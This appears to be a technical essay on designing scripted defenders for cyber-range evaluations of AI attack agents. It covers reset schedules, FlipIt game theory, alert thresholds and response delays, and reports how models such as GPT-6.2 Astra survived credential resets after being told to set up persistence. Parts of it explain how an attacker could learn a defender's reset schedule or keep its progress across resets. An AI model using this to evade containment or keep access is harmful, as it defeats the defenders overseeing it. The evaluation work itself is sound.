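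| Kimi K2.6 | 24 of 128 | 7 of 128 |

The fall from 52 to 17 is large, but it measures the effect of hardening a system in advance, with no defender watching the agent or responding to it. The 17 of 128 (13%) therefore does not estimate the chance of surviving a scripted defender's reset.

The results show that withdrawing one set of credentials and rebooting a machine is often not enough to remove an AI agent that has prepared for it. They are much weaker evidence about a thorough clean-up, because the evaluator withdrew only the credentials the agent started with, while a company might reset every password on the network, and no test wiped a machine and restored it from a clean copy. The agents were also explicitly instructed to set up persistence, which an agent told only to reach a database might never attempt. On the other hand, 40 turns is short compared with a run lasting many hours,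 and the two Astra models that solved Zero Energy were not among the five tested.

### One machine at a time, or everywhere together

Suppose an attacker holds three machines and can retake any one of them from the other two in 20 minutes. A script that reimages one machine every hour will never leave the attacker with fewer than two. Reimaging all three at once takes as many wipes as three hours of that script and leaves the attacker with none, although it could still return if it had a working password and another way in.

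This is the main argument for removing an attacker from every system at once. CISA warns that attackers often have several ways back into a network and can "hop back" into clean areas after a poorly coordinated removal. It therefore wants agencies to account for every way the attacker could keep access before they start. Acting early can also tip off the attacker, who may then change methods. In a joint advisory published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), five countries similarly tell responders to collect evidence first and then avoid revealing that they have found the intruder.

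The SolarWinds guidance sets out a coordinated removal in detail, and CISA insists on the order. In shortened form:

1. Cut the whole network off from the internet.
2. Reset krbtgt twice, removing known malicious programs during the wait.
3. Rebuild or reimage the machines the attacker altered.
4. Replace passwords, keys and other secrets.
5. Separate the cloud systems from the office network, clean them and revoke their tokens.
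6. Reboot every server and workstation, check the work, and reconnect.

The first step makes the 10-hour krbtgt wait much less dangerous, because an attacker outside the network can't use it. Reimaging before replacing the passwords keeps staff from typing new ones into compromised machines. On a range, however, the first step may end the test. An agent whose only connection comes from outside can do nothing until the network reconnects, though one that starts inside can keep working throughout.

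The argument for acting at once is that an attacker can do a lot of damage while responders investigate. NIST warns that delaying containment to study an attacker in a monitored environment can be dangerous, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems. It also suggests letting security tools do some containment automatically, such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. But NIST doesn't recommend searching only the machine that raised the alarm, because a superficial search could let the incident continue elsewhere indefinitely.

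These positions overlap, because responders can isolate machines quickly and delay full removal until they know how far the attacker has spread. CISA's own playbook puts containment before eradication. The positions still differ on whether early isolation is worth the risk of alerting the attacker.

The case for isolating before investigating is much stronger when the attacker is fast. CISA thought the SolarWinds attackers might in many cases have had high-level access for months, so a few more days of quiet investigation could be worthwhile if it meant removing them completely. On Zero Energy, a two-day investigation would have outlasted the median run of either Astra model.

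A simple script that acts on each machine as soon as an alert fires is a reasonable model of an automatic containment tool, but a poor model of an incident-response team, which would also search for other footholds. A coordinated removal might still have stopped an agent that the script did not.

A script can also imitate coordinated removal, for example by isolating every machine at hour 8, cleaning them all, replacing every credential and then reconnecting them. It would probably do this better than most companies, because the tester already has a complete list of machines and accounts, whereas real responders have to work out what the attacker has touched. Organisations have also struggled to identify the right steps and their "correct sequencing", according to Jermaine Roebuck, a CISA official quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk. A tester could make the script more realistic by leaving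 one compromised machine or one stolen password out of the clean-up, and could then compare the agent's success rate with its rate after a perfect removal at the same hour.

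## Resets and cut-offs on a fixed schedule

Suppose the removal is perfect. At hour $T$ the script cuts off every machine the attacker holds, cancels every password, ticket and open session, and leaves no way back in. Nobody needs to run this test, because the undefended runs already give the result. A run that finished before hour $T$ would still have succeeded, and a run still going at hour $T$ would have failed:

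$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{undefended runs that finished before } T}{\text{all undefended runs}}$$

Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours 18 minutes and its median run took 15.4 hours. A cut-off at 5 hours would therefore have left it with 0 successes in 12 runs, and a cut-off at 15.4 hours would have left it with 6. A cut-off after the slowest run would have changed nothing, so the score could range from 0% to 100% depending on the cut-off.

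Between those points, the fastest time and the median give only a range for the score. At hour 10 it could be anything from 1 to 6 of 12. For GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 42.6 hours, it could be anything from 0 to 5 of the 11 completed runs. A score for one cut-off mostly reflects the tester's choice of hour, but if testers list every run's finishing time, readers can work out the score for whatever cut-off they think realistic.

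Twelve runs is also a small sample, so chance could have affected the results a lot. At the 95% confidence level, zero successes in 12 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and six in 12 with anything from 21% to 79%. A cut-off at hour 5 comes only 18 minutes before the fastest of the 12 runs finished, and a hundred runs might well include a faster one.

The calculation assumes complete containment. If a ticket or a forgotten foothold outlasts the cut-off, some of the later runs will also succeed, and the true rate will be higher than the calculated one.

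It also assumes that the attacker behaves as it did without a defender. This is safe if nobody tells the agent about the cut-off, because the defender does nothing before hour $T$ that the agent could react to. An agent that knows it has ten hours may hurry or take more risks, so testers should record what they told it.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on the agent's goal and starting point. If the agent must keep control for two hours to succeed, a cut-off at hour 10 stops every run that gained control after hour 8. The Zero Energy agents began with an unintended foothold. If breaking in from outside had taken them another three hours, a cut-off at hour 10 would have stopped every run that took more than seven hours from the foothold.

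A tester might still run the defended version to check these assumptions. If the calculation predicts 6 successes in 12 runs and the defended version produces 11, the containment probably leaks or the agent has changed its behaviour.

### Repeated resets and the longest gap

A company that restores its servers every night doesn't know when an attack will start, so the first reset may come ten minutes into the attack or 23 hours into it. Suppose the attacker needs $a$ uninterrupted hours, and the defender resets everything every $\tau$ hours. The first reset is then equally likely to come at any time between 0 and $\tau$. The attacker succeeds before it only if it comes after hour $a$, which has probability

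$$P = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{a}{\tau}\right)$$

Every later gap between resets lasts exactly $\tau$ hours. The attacker is certain to succeed in the first full gap if $a < \tau$, and never succeeds if $a > \tau$, however long the test lasts.

When success is certain, it also comes quickly. If the first reset interrupts the attacker at hour $u$, it starts again and finishes at hour $u + a$, which is always before hour $2a$. Averaged over all starting times, the attack takes $a + a^2/(2\tau)$ hours. For an attack that needs six hours:

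| Reset interval | Success before the first reset | Success in a 24-hour test | Average time to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0% | 0% | – |
| 7 hours | 14% | 100% | 8.6 hours |
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% | 7.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 75% | 100% | 6.8 hours |

A nightly restore delays this attack by 45 minutes on average, while a reset every five hours stops it completely. The success rate rises from 0% to 100% as the reset interval increases from five to seven hours, so if a tester picks an interval in this range without knowing $a$, that choice largely determines the result.

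Random intervals work very differently, even if resets still come every five hours on average. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, a reset is equally likely at every moment, no matter how long ago the last one happened. The chance that six hours pass without a reset is $e^{-6/5}$, or 30.1%, which is also the attacker's chance of success by hour 6.

Let $S(t)$ be the chance that the attacker has succeeded by hour $t$. To finish at some later hour $t$, it must have started again after a reset at hour $t-6$, must not have succeeded before that reset, and must have had no reset since. Resets come at a rate of one fifth per hour, so $S$ grows at the rate

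$$S'(t) = \tfrac{1}{5}\,e^{-6/5}\,\bigl[1 - S(t-6)\bigr]$$

From hour 6 to hour 12 the bracket equals 1, because nobody can succeed in under six hours. $S$ therefore rises by 6.02 percentage points an hour and reaches 66.3% at hour 12. Putting those values back into the bracket gives the next six hours, and so on:

| Hours since the attack began | Fixed 5-hour resets | Random resets averaging 5 hours |
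|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 66% |
| 18 | 0% | 85% |
| 24 | 0% | 93% |

Both defenders reset the network 4.8 times a day on average. The random one fails because 30% of its gaps last longer than six hours, and the attacker needs only one such gap. Random resets would have to come about once an hour to keep the attacker's success rate below 5% over 24 hours. Random gaps spread evenly between four and six hours would do no harm, because none would last longer than six hours. The longest gap therefore matters much more here than the average.

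### When attack times vary or progress survives

Real attacks vary in length, which makes the jump from 0% to 100% less sudden. At least one of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs finished in under six hours. Suppose a full reset every six hours gives the model a fresh attempt with a 1 in 12 chance of success. Over 24 hours it gets four attempts and succeeds with probability $1-(11/12)^4$, or 29%. Over a week it gets 28 attempts and the probability is 91%.

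The length of the test therefore matters almost as much as the interval. Money would hardly limit this attacker, since GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost roughly $10 an hour, or less than $2,000 for a week of attempts.

All of this assumes that a reset takes the attacker back to the beginning, although the agent's notes may survive it. Suppose a share $s$ of the attacker's progress survives each reset. Its progress just before a reset then climbs towards

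$$\tau + s\tau + s^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\tau}{1-s}$$

The attack eventually succeeds if this limit is greater than $a$, which means that $s$ is greater than $1-\tau/a$. For the six-hour attack and five-hour resets, the threshold is one sixth. If half the progress survives each reset, the attacker always finishes within ten hours, whereas the same schedule stops the attack completely if no progress survives. For an attack that needs 15.4 hours, more than about 68% of the progress would have to survive each five-hour reset.

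A single figure for the share of progress an agent keeps after a reset is crude, because the agent may keep everything it has learned but lose all its access. Testers can still measure it by resetting the network once, at hour 5, and comparing the time the agent then takes to finish with the time taken by an agent starting from nothing.

### FlipIt: a game of hidden takeovers

These calculations leave out the cost of resets. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) includes it in a game about when to reset a system that an attacker may have secretly taken over. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but each move has a cost, and neither player sees the other's moves. The defender learns whether it had lost control only by moving again, and the move is wasted if it hadn't.

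Each player's score is the time it holds the resource, minus a penalty for each move. In the simplest example, the penalty is one second, so a player who holds the resource for 60 seconds and moves ten times scores 50.

In the basic case both players move at regular intervals from random starting points. The defender moves $d$ times a day and the attacker $r$ times. The defender's share of control is

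$$\begin{cases} 1-\dfrac{r}{2d} & \text{if } d \ge r \\[2ex] \dfrac{d}{2r} & \text{if } d < r \end{cases}$$

The first line follows from how long each takeover lasts. The attacker moves at a random point between two resets, so it keeps control for half a gap on average, or $1/(2d)$ days. It does this $r$ times a day, so it holds the resource for $r/(2d)$ of the time. The second line is the same calculation with the players swapped. In *BG-FlipIn*, Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025) start from the same shares and add a disloyal or careless insider.

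If the attacker takes over once a day and the defender resets every six hours, the defender has control 87.5% of the time. Resetting every three hours raises this to 93.75%. Doubling the reset rate halves the attacker's share of the time but also doubles the resources used for resets.

A defender facing an attacker with a fixed rate can therefore calculate the best interval. If each reset costs $k$ days of control, the defender's score is $1 - r/(2d) - kd$, which is highest when

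$$d = \sqrt{\frac{r}{2k}}$$

provided this is at least $r$. Against one takeover a day, a reset that costs an hour of lost work is worth doing about every seven hours. If it costs only five minutes, the best interval is two hours. van Dijk and colleagues expected virtual machines to help defenders for this reason, since restoring one from a clean image is much cheaper than rebuilding a physical computer.

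When the attacker also chooses its rate, and both players move periodically and respond as well as possible to each other, the player with the higher move cost scores zero. If the costs are equal, both score zero and each has control half the time.

A defender with cheap moves can also make attacking unprofitable. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, give the example of a $10,000 attack that steals 10,000 keys, each worth $4 a year to the attacker. The stolen keys bring in $40,000 a year, so the attacker recovers the cost in three months. If the defender replaces the keys slightly more often than every three months, a rational attacker gives up.

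Cheaper attacks shorten this interval. The median cost of a successful Zero Energy run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If attackers had no other costs and the network's value to them stayed the same, the defender would have to reset about two and a half times as often to make attacks unprofitable. A range test won't show this deterrent effect, though, because the agent keeps going until it succeeds or exhausts its budget, whether or not the attack would be profitable.

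FlipIt also measures how much of the time each side holds control, which most AI range tests do not. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to whole-network attacks in which the attacker wants lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Zero Energy was a one-time mission in which the agent needed control only once, so a defender who controlled the research domain 87.5% of the time would still have lost. FlipIt's score would suit a range that counts how many hours the agent holds each machine.

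A small extension of the basic game allows for incomplete resets. In one variant van Dijk and colleagues describe, the defender can either patch a machine or reinstall it at greater cost. Reinstalling always works, but patching fails if the attacker's last move used a flaw nobody else knew about. A script that patches every night could therefore log a reset each time without ever regaining control.

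### What an attacker gains by learning the schedule

Van Dijk and colleagues proved that when neither player learns anything during the game, evenly spaced moves from a random starting point beat randomly spaced moves at the same average rate. When the gaps vary, an attacker that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long one. It waits an average of five hours for the next reset if the gaps are exponentially distributed with a mean of five hours, compared with 2.5 hours if resets come exactly every five hours.

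The ranking changes if the attacker can find out when the last reset happened. If resets are periodic, the attacker can then predict the next one and take over immediately afterwards, which leaves the defender with almost no control. This knowledge doesn't help against exponential gaps, because the chance of a reset doesn't depend on the time since the last one. van Dijk and colleagues also tested a mixed schedule, in which the defender waits a fixed time after each reset and then a random extra time. It did better than purely exponential gaps in their experiments.

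An attacker can learn the schedule by trial and error. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) trained a program this way to play FlipIt with no prior knowledge of its opponent. Against a periodic opponent, it learned to move right after each of the opponent's moves. An attack agent that trains on the same range thousands of times could learn that the network resets at hour 5. Varying the time of the first reset between runs prevents it from memorising the hour, but it could still work out the interval after seeing a few resets. A language model that starts each run with no memory of other runs can learn only from that run's resets.

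Bowers and colleagues use the problem of predictable resets to argue against the common rule that staff must change their passwords every 90 days. An attacker who steals a password again just after each change has control almost all the time, so they recommend random intervals. Their worked example values an email account at $2 a day and a password change at $17, based on the average cost of a help-desk call in a 2004 case study. The attacker pays between $4 and $30 for a stolen password, the range of black-market prices in a 2008 report:

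| Attacker's cost per password | Best average gap between changes | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 289 days | steals the password every 35 days |
| $10 | 116 days | steals it every 38 days |
| $18 | 66 days | steals it every 42 days |
| $20 | 10 days | gives up |

The best gap between changes falls from 66 days to 10 when the price rises by $2 to $20, because frequent changes can then drive the attacker away at a cost the defender will accept. Bowers and colleagues call their figures illustrative, and small errors in them could produce a very different schedule, so the model is a poor source of specific timings, though it shows which costs matter.

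The case against fixed intervals also depends on FlipIt's assumption that a takeover is instantaneous. If an attacker needs six hours and resets come every five, knowing the schedule doesn't help, because even an attempt that starts right after a reset will be interrupted. If resets come every eight hours, an attacker who knows the schedule can start right after one and succeed on its first attempt, while an attacker who starts at a random time has a 25% chance of doing so. But the second attacker will still succeed within 12 hours of starting, and knowing the schedule would save it only 2.25 hours on average.

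### When a fixed interval is the best response

In later versions of FlipIt, attacks take time, and resetting at fixed intervals does well even when the attacker sees every reset. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) summarises a 2013 result by Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags for a single resource. If the attacker notices each reset immediately but needs a random amount of time to regain control, periodic resets and immediate attacks are best responses to each other. In some cases the attacker does better by not attacking at all.

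*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) extended this to several machines and limited how often each side could act. It proved that periodic resets are a best response when the attacker draws its waiting time before each attack independently from one fixed distribution. A reset wipes out any attack in progress, as in the repeated-reset calculation above.

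Even spacing helps because extending a short gap between resets adds protected time, while extending a long one may only give the attacker more time in control. Suppose the attacker needs six hours to take over a machine and the defender can reset it only twice in ten hours. Gaps of five and five hours protect the machine for all ten hours. Gaps of two and eight protect it for only eight, because the attacker gains control six hours into the longer gap.

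Two modelling choices limit how far the result applies to a range. Zhang and colleagues treat the machines as independent, so taking one never helps the attacker take another, though in a network attack it usually does. They also score time in control minus costs, as FlipIt does. Still, their attacker is much more like an AI agent than FlipIt's is, because it needs time to work and can notice when it has lost access.

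Zhang and colleagues also study a version in which the defender announces its schedule first and the attacker then chooses the best reply. A published scripted defender is in this position, since anyone can read its rules before attacking. For this case, they provide an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal way to divide a limited number of resets among the machines.

All these schedules require the defender to know how long attacks take. Zheng and colleagues drop that requirement. Their defender starts with a list of possible intervals between resets and learns from experience which is best. At each reset, it finds out whether the attacker got in since the previous one and, if so, how long that took.

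The defender learns more from long gaps between resets than from short ones. If an attack succeeds seven hours into a ten-hour gap, the defender can infer that a six-hour gap would have stopped it and an eight-hour gap would not. With a six-hour gap, it would have learned only that the attack needed at least six hours. The algorithm therefore keeps trying the longest interval still on its list and removes those whose losses look too high. Its total extra loss, compared with using the best interval from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of resets, so the average extra loss per reset shrinks towards zero.

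By the same reasoning, an undefended run that takes 15.4 hours shows the result of every earlier cut-off. But the method needs many successful attacks to learn from. Zheng and colleagues had in mind services like Facebook, which at the time dealt with about 600,000 compromised logins a day. A dozen range runs would give only a rough estimate. The tester would also have to do the learning beforehand and then fix the interval, to keep the defender scripted.

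### Evidence from password expiry

Password expiry is the scheduled reset with the longest record in ordinary companies, and its results are discouraging. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied more than 7,700 old accounts at a university that had required a new password every three months, and reported the results in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. They tested how well someone who knew an earlier password could guess its replacement. Fewer than five guesses were enough for 17% of accounts. An attacker with a stolen copy of the scrambled password file, which allows unlimited guessing, could find 41% of the new passwords within about three seconds each.

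People often make only a small change to the old password, so the attacker keeps much of their progress after the reset. The figures probably overstate the problem for a typical account, because the researchers sampled only accounts where they had already cracked an earlier password. The figures also don't apply to randomly generated passwords.

Changing a password does little to stop an attacker who is guessing, even if the new password is unrelated to the old one. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015), in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*, concluded that the benefit of expiry is minor at best. An attacker who can try every possible password in a year is certain to find one that never changes. If the password changes at random every three months, the attacker can try a quarter of the possibilities in each period and succeeds within the year with probability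 $1-(3/4)^4$, or 68%. Even with constant changes, the probability falls only to 63%. Each change makes passwords the attacker has ruled out possible again, but every new guess still has some chance of being right. By contrast, a six-hour attack has no chance against resets every five hours if none of its progress survives.

These studies provide little evidence about a reset at hour 5 of an intrusion. Under a 90-day rule, a scheduled password change has about a 1 in 140 chance of falling within a 15.4-hour attack. The studies are more useful for deciding how a script should choose the new passwords. Most scripts would generate them at random, which suits administrator and service accounts if the company's software does the same. For ordinary staff accounts, random passwords make the defender look stronger than a company whose employees choose their own. A tester could give some of those accounts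 a slightly altered version of the old password and see how many the agent recovers.

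## Containment after an alert

Unlike a scheduled reset, an alert-triggered rule depends on evidence, so its author has to choose how much evidence to require and how long the defender then waits before acting. These choices affect each other, because requiring more alerts reduces mistakes but starts the delay later.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Containment rules that react to weaker signs of attack miss fewer attacks but act on more false alarms, which innocent staff activity can trigger. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this trade-off on a simulated technology company with 200 staff and 26 types of attack. Simple signatures, which compare single events with known bad patterns, caught 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A script that isolated a machine after every alert would act wrongly about every 19 seconds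 on average. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the same signatures caught only 1% of attacks.

A detector that combined weak signals from linked people, machines and services caught 65% with at most one false alarm a day. Canale acknowledges that this is a best case, because the simulated company logs everything and can tie each event to an identity. Still, the choice of alert matters a great deal, and a test report that gives the rule only as "isolate after a serious alert" doesn't specify which alert was used.

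Requiring a second alert before isolating a machine is a simple way to reduce mistaken isolations. Suppose each of 20 machines raises a false alert once every ten days on average. A rule that isolates a machine for four hours at the first alert will wrongly isolate two machines a day, so staff lose 8 of their 480 daily machine-hours. A rule that waits for a second alert on the same machine within an hour will wrongly isolate a machine only about once every four months. This estimate assumes that false alerts are independent, but one software update can set off several together. The two-alert rule also never responds to an attacker who sets off only one alert per machine.

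Current AI agents may set off many alerts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an attack agent that was told to be stealthy but still produced large numbers of alerts, and an AI defender detected it readily. That test dates from April, and models have improved a lot since then, so a tester should count the alerts each new model sets off in undefended runs before choosing a trigger.

### Why a range needs ordinary users

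On a range with no staff, almost every alert comes from the attacker and taking a machine offline disrupts nobody, so the best rule is to isolate everything at the first alert. Nyberg and Johnson (2023) make the same point about their simulator in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, where a defender scored only on protecting its targets could shut off the whole system immediately. They therefore penalise the defender for every defence it switches on, much as the second CAGE challenge penalises each Restore.

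*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) evaluates automated defenders on a cyber range with 37 virtual machines. An automated attack tool, which chooses its actions using machine-learning models and rules of thumb, had two hours, roughly the time it needed to reach its goals unopposed. Simulated staff sent emails, opened files and used internal websites, while a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines. Every 30 seconds the defender could shut down one machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

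The scripted defender acted on a machine as soon as it saw a sign of attack there. Nyberg and colleagues compared it with doing nothing, with defenders trained by trial and error, and with five people experienced in reading security logs. They added up a cost for every machine the attacker controlled and a cost for every machine the defender disrupted. With simulated staff present, the averages were:

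| Attacker | Defender | Attack cost | Disruption cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the payroll server | None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| | Script | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| | Trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| | People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Explores widely | None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| | Script | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| | Trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
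| | People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The script beats the human defenders on attack cost against the direct attacker, but its total is more than three times as bad as theirs and worse than having no defender. Only three people faced the direct attacker and two faced the exploring one, but the gap is very large.

The ranking also depends on how the tester weighs the two costs. Attack costs would have to count 5.7 times as much for the script to beat doing nothing against the direct attacker, but only 1.15 times as much against the exploring attacker. A hospital operator and a company that guards weapons designs could reasonably choose different defenders from the same results.

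Without the simulated staff, the script's total cost against the direct attacker was 4,721, about half the total with them. Its attack cost was also lower, at 931 instead of 1,479. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that attack cost was higher with the staff because the attacker gained time while the defender dealt with false alerts. The defender can take only one action every 30 seconds, so a false alarm on one machine can delay its response on another.

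In an early version of one range, the simulated users could switch machines on, and they kept restarting the ones the defender had shut down. An early version of the traffic block also cut machines off from the monitoring server, so the defender received no further alerts from any machine it had blocked. An isolation rule should leave that connection open.

### Reporting success beside disruption

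A tester can avoid choosing a weight by reporting the attacker's success rate and the disruption separately. Two figures would cover most of the disruption: the number of clean machines the defender isolated or wiped, and the machine-hours staff lost. A 10% success rate means something very different if staff lost 5 machine-hours than if they lost 400.

Some test systems combine everything into one score. *BlueSTAR* uses

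$$R = P \cdot M \cdot (1 - 0.2D)$$

where $P$ falls as the attacker gains access, $M$ falls as it damages the organisation's main functions, and $D$ runs from 0 to 1 as the defender isolates or restarts machines the attacker isn't on. The score covers the whole run, so it rewards an early response, which a simple success rate may not. But a defender that isolates every clean machine loses at most 20% of its score. If an unopposed attacker would have halved the score, shutting down the network still looks like a good result. Publishing $P$, $M$ and $D$ separately would let readers judge for themselves.

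Runs with no attacker show how often the defender would disrupt normal activity, and they are cheap because there is no model to pay for. Runs with no defender show whether an attack fails for reasons unrelated to the defense. Nyberg and colleagues at first credited their defenders with blocking an attack tool that was malfunctioning, and noticed only when they compared the results with undefended runs. After that, they began each day with an undefended run.

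### Hammar and Stadler's stopping experiments

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) treats the choice of how many alerts a rule should wait for as an optimal stopping problem. In this type of problem, someone watches uncertain evidence and must pick the best moment to act.

Hammar and Stadler built an emulated network of 31 components, including servers and a public gateway, with three client programs generating ordinary traffic. In each 30-second time step, an attack had a 20% chance of starting, so it began after two and a half minutes on average. The attacker then worked through a fixed list of actions that took about 11 minutes. They used a noisy attacker and a stealthy one, whose scans set off fewer alerts. The defender's only available action was to block the gateway, which ended the attack but also cut off the clients.

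The defender earned 10 points for each step of normal service and 100 for blocking the gateway during an attack. It lost 100 points for blocking before an attack began and 100 for each step it let an attack continue. Hammar and Stadler recorded alerts and login attempts over 11,000 steps on the emulated network, then trained defenders in a faster simulation that drew on those records.

They compared the trained defenders with two simple rules and an ideal:

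- Blocking at the first alert came too early in 80% of episodes.
- Blocking at step 6, just after the average start of an attack, came too early in 50%. (A 20% chance per step implies a third or less, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)
- A defender that knew exactly when the attack began set an upper limit on the score.

The trained defenders came close to that limit and beat both simple rules by a wide margin. In effect, they learned to block the gateway with high probability once total alerts passed a threshold of about 130. The threshold was somewhat higher against the noisy attacker. Severe alerts counted most, then warnings, then login attempts. Against the stealthy attacker, they were more likely to block too early.

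A tester shouldn't copy the threshold of 130 alerts. The trained defenders reached their decision after five or six steps on average, or about three minutes, so their network produced alerts very quickly. The figure is also a running total. On a network with ten false alerts an hour, the rule would fire at hour 13 even with no attacker. It would then be a scheduled cut-off that came before the end of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. Counting only the alerts from the last few minutes avoids this.

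### The probability behind the threshold

Hammar and Stadler also prove that the best rule has a simple form: block the gateway once the probability that an attack has started reaches a certain level. If $b$ is that probability after one step, it first rises to $b^- = b + 0.2(1-b)$, because an attack may have started since. The defender then updates it with the new alerts $o$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b' = \frac{b^- f_1(o)}{b^- f_1(o) + (1-b^-) f_0(o)}$$

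Here $f_1(o)$ is the chance of seeing those alerts during an attack and $f_0(o)$ the chance of seeing them on a normal day.

In their small example, each step brings between 0 and 4 alerts normally and between 0 and 5 during an attack, with every number equally likely. The best threshold is a 35.7% probability of attack, so the defender should act even when there is probably no attack. Five alerts in one step would prove that an attack was under way. If the defender sees no alerts at all, the formula still puts the probability of an attack at 17% after the first step, 30% after the second and 39% after the third. The third figure is above the threshold, so the best defender blocks the gateway at that step.

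This follows from the assumption that an attack has a one in five chance of starting every 30 seconds. In a real company the chance is tiny, so the same alerts would justify a much weaker response. A trigger tuned on a range where every run contains an attack will act far too readily in a company, and will make the defence look better than one the company could actually use.

### Three actions in order of severity

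A follow-up paper, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022), lowered the chance of an attack starting to 1% per step, so that it began after 50 minutes on average. It also gave the defender three actions to use in a fixed order: revoke user certificates, block the internet addresses its detection software had flagged, and block all traffic through the gateway. The novice attacker lost after the first action, the experienced one after the second and the expert only after the third.

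They proved that, if alerts relate to attacks in a certain way, the best rule has a separate threshold for each action, and the threshold never falls from one action to the next. Blocking the gateway therefore requires at least as much confidence as revoking certificates. The rule is easy to script and resembles how a cautious security team would escalate.

Hammar and Stadler again compared their trained defender with one that acted on every alert and one that knew exactly when the attack began. They also added Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, set to drop traffic according to its own rules. The trained defender prevented nearly every intrusion, rarely acted before one had begun, and did significantly better than Snort or the first-alert rule. The trained defender did less well against the experienced and expert attackers, whose alerts mostly looked like those from normal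 traffic.

These results appear as graphs without exact figures. Snort drops individual packets, so its score depends on the choice to count every 100 dropped packets as one defensive action. Each evaluation used 500 simulated episodes but only five on the emulated network, where the defender did slightly worse. All the attackers followed fixed lists, so the experiments don't show how well the thresholds work against an agent that changes its approach after losing access.

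As with learned reset intervals, a tester who fixes the learned thresholds before the test still has a scripted defender.

### How false alerts change the ranking of defenders

Nyberg and Johnson tested how well a first-alert rule works when detection is unreliable. Their "tripwire" rule switches on a defence as soon as the detector reports an attack step that the defence would block. They compared it with a trained defender and a random one in a small simulated network, using 15 combinations of false-alert and missed-alert rates. Averaged over all 15, the trained defender scored −50, the random one −72 and the tripwire −73.

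The tripwire's poor average includes results with detectors so bad that their alerts carry no information. Missed alerts hurt the tripwire most, because it does nothing until an alert fires. Simple rules also lose less performance than trained defenders as networks grow. When Nyberg and Johnson set both error rates at 10% and enlarged the network model, the tripwire beat the trained defender at every size above the smallest.

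Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026), in *The MAL Simulator*, repeated the comparison on a simulated copy of the 37-machine network. Costs again combine attack and disruption:

| Defender | Cost with perfect alerts | Cost with 1% false and 1% missed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First-alert script | 6,147 | 61,653 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 6,501 | 62,453 |
| Trained with false and missed alerts | 9,614 | 60,355 |
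| None | 81,009 | 81,336 |

With perfect alerts, the script performs best because it disables the attacker's first machine almost at once. With a 1% error rate, the defender trained on noisy alerts beats it by only 2%, but the script's own cost is ten times what it was with perfect alerts.

A 1% error rate applies to every attack step the detector watches for, at every time step. The models used for training had about 260 attack steps on average, so the defender would see two or three false alerts per time step. The chance of a time step with no false alerts is about 7% ($0.99^{260}$). On the real range, the measured false-alert rates were 1.7% without simulated staff and 3.3% with them.

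The simulator represents staff only as a false-alert rate spread evenly over the network. On the range, Nyberg and colleagues found that some kinds of event, and the machines people used, produced more false alerts. A script on the range would therefore keep cutting off the same few employees, and a tester who scattered alerts at random would miss this.

### Fixed and random delays

If the tester has chosen a trigger and the defender's response removes the attacker completely, the tester still has to decide how long the response takes. Most scripts use a fixed delay, but a real response may take ten minutes one day and six hours the next. This variation changes the result even if the average delay stays the same.

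In this example, an attack has five stages, and the alert fires at the start. Each stage takes a random, exponentially distributed time with a mean of one hour, so the whole attack takes five hours on average. Nyberg and Johnson also draw the times of their attack steps from an exponential distribution.

With a fixed delay of $D$ hours, the attacker succeeds if it can finish five stages in that time. The number of stages it could finish in $D$ hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean $D$, so its chance of success is one minus the chance of finishing four or fewer:

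$$P_{\text{fixed}} = 1 - e^{-D}\left(1 + D + \frac{D^2}{2} + \frac{D^3}{6} + \frac{D^4}{24}\right)$$

For a two-hour delay the bracket equals 7, and $1 - 7e^{-2}$ is 5.3%.

Now let the delay be exponential too, with a mean of $m$ hours. Each stage becomes a race between the attacker and the defender. The attacker finishes a stage at a rate of 1 per hour and the defender responds at a rate of $1/m$ per hour, so the attacker wins the race with probability

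$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/m} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

As with exponential gaps between resets, the time already elapsed makes no difference, so each stage is a fresh race with the same odds. The attacker has to win five in a row:

$$P_{\text{random}} = \left(\frac{m}{m+1}\right)^5$$

For a mean of two hours this is $(2/3)^5$, or 13%.

Many real delays fall between these extremes because a response has several parts. Suppose it has two, such as reading the alert and then carrying out the isolation, and each takes an exponentially distributed time with mean $m/2$. The attacker must finish five stages before the defender finishes both parts. At any point, the next step to finish is the attacker's with probability $p = m/(m+2)$, so the attacker succeeds with probability $p^5(1 + 5(1-p))$.

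| Average delay | Fixed | Two random parts | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
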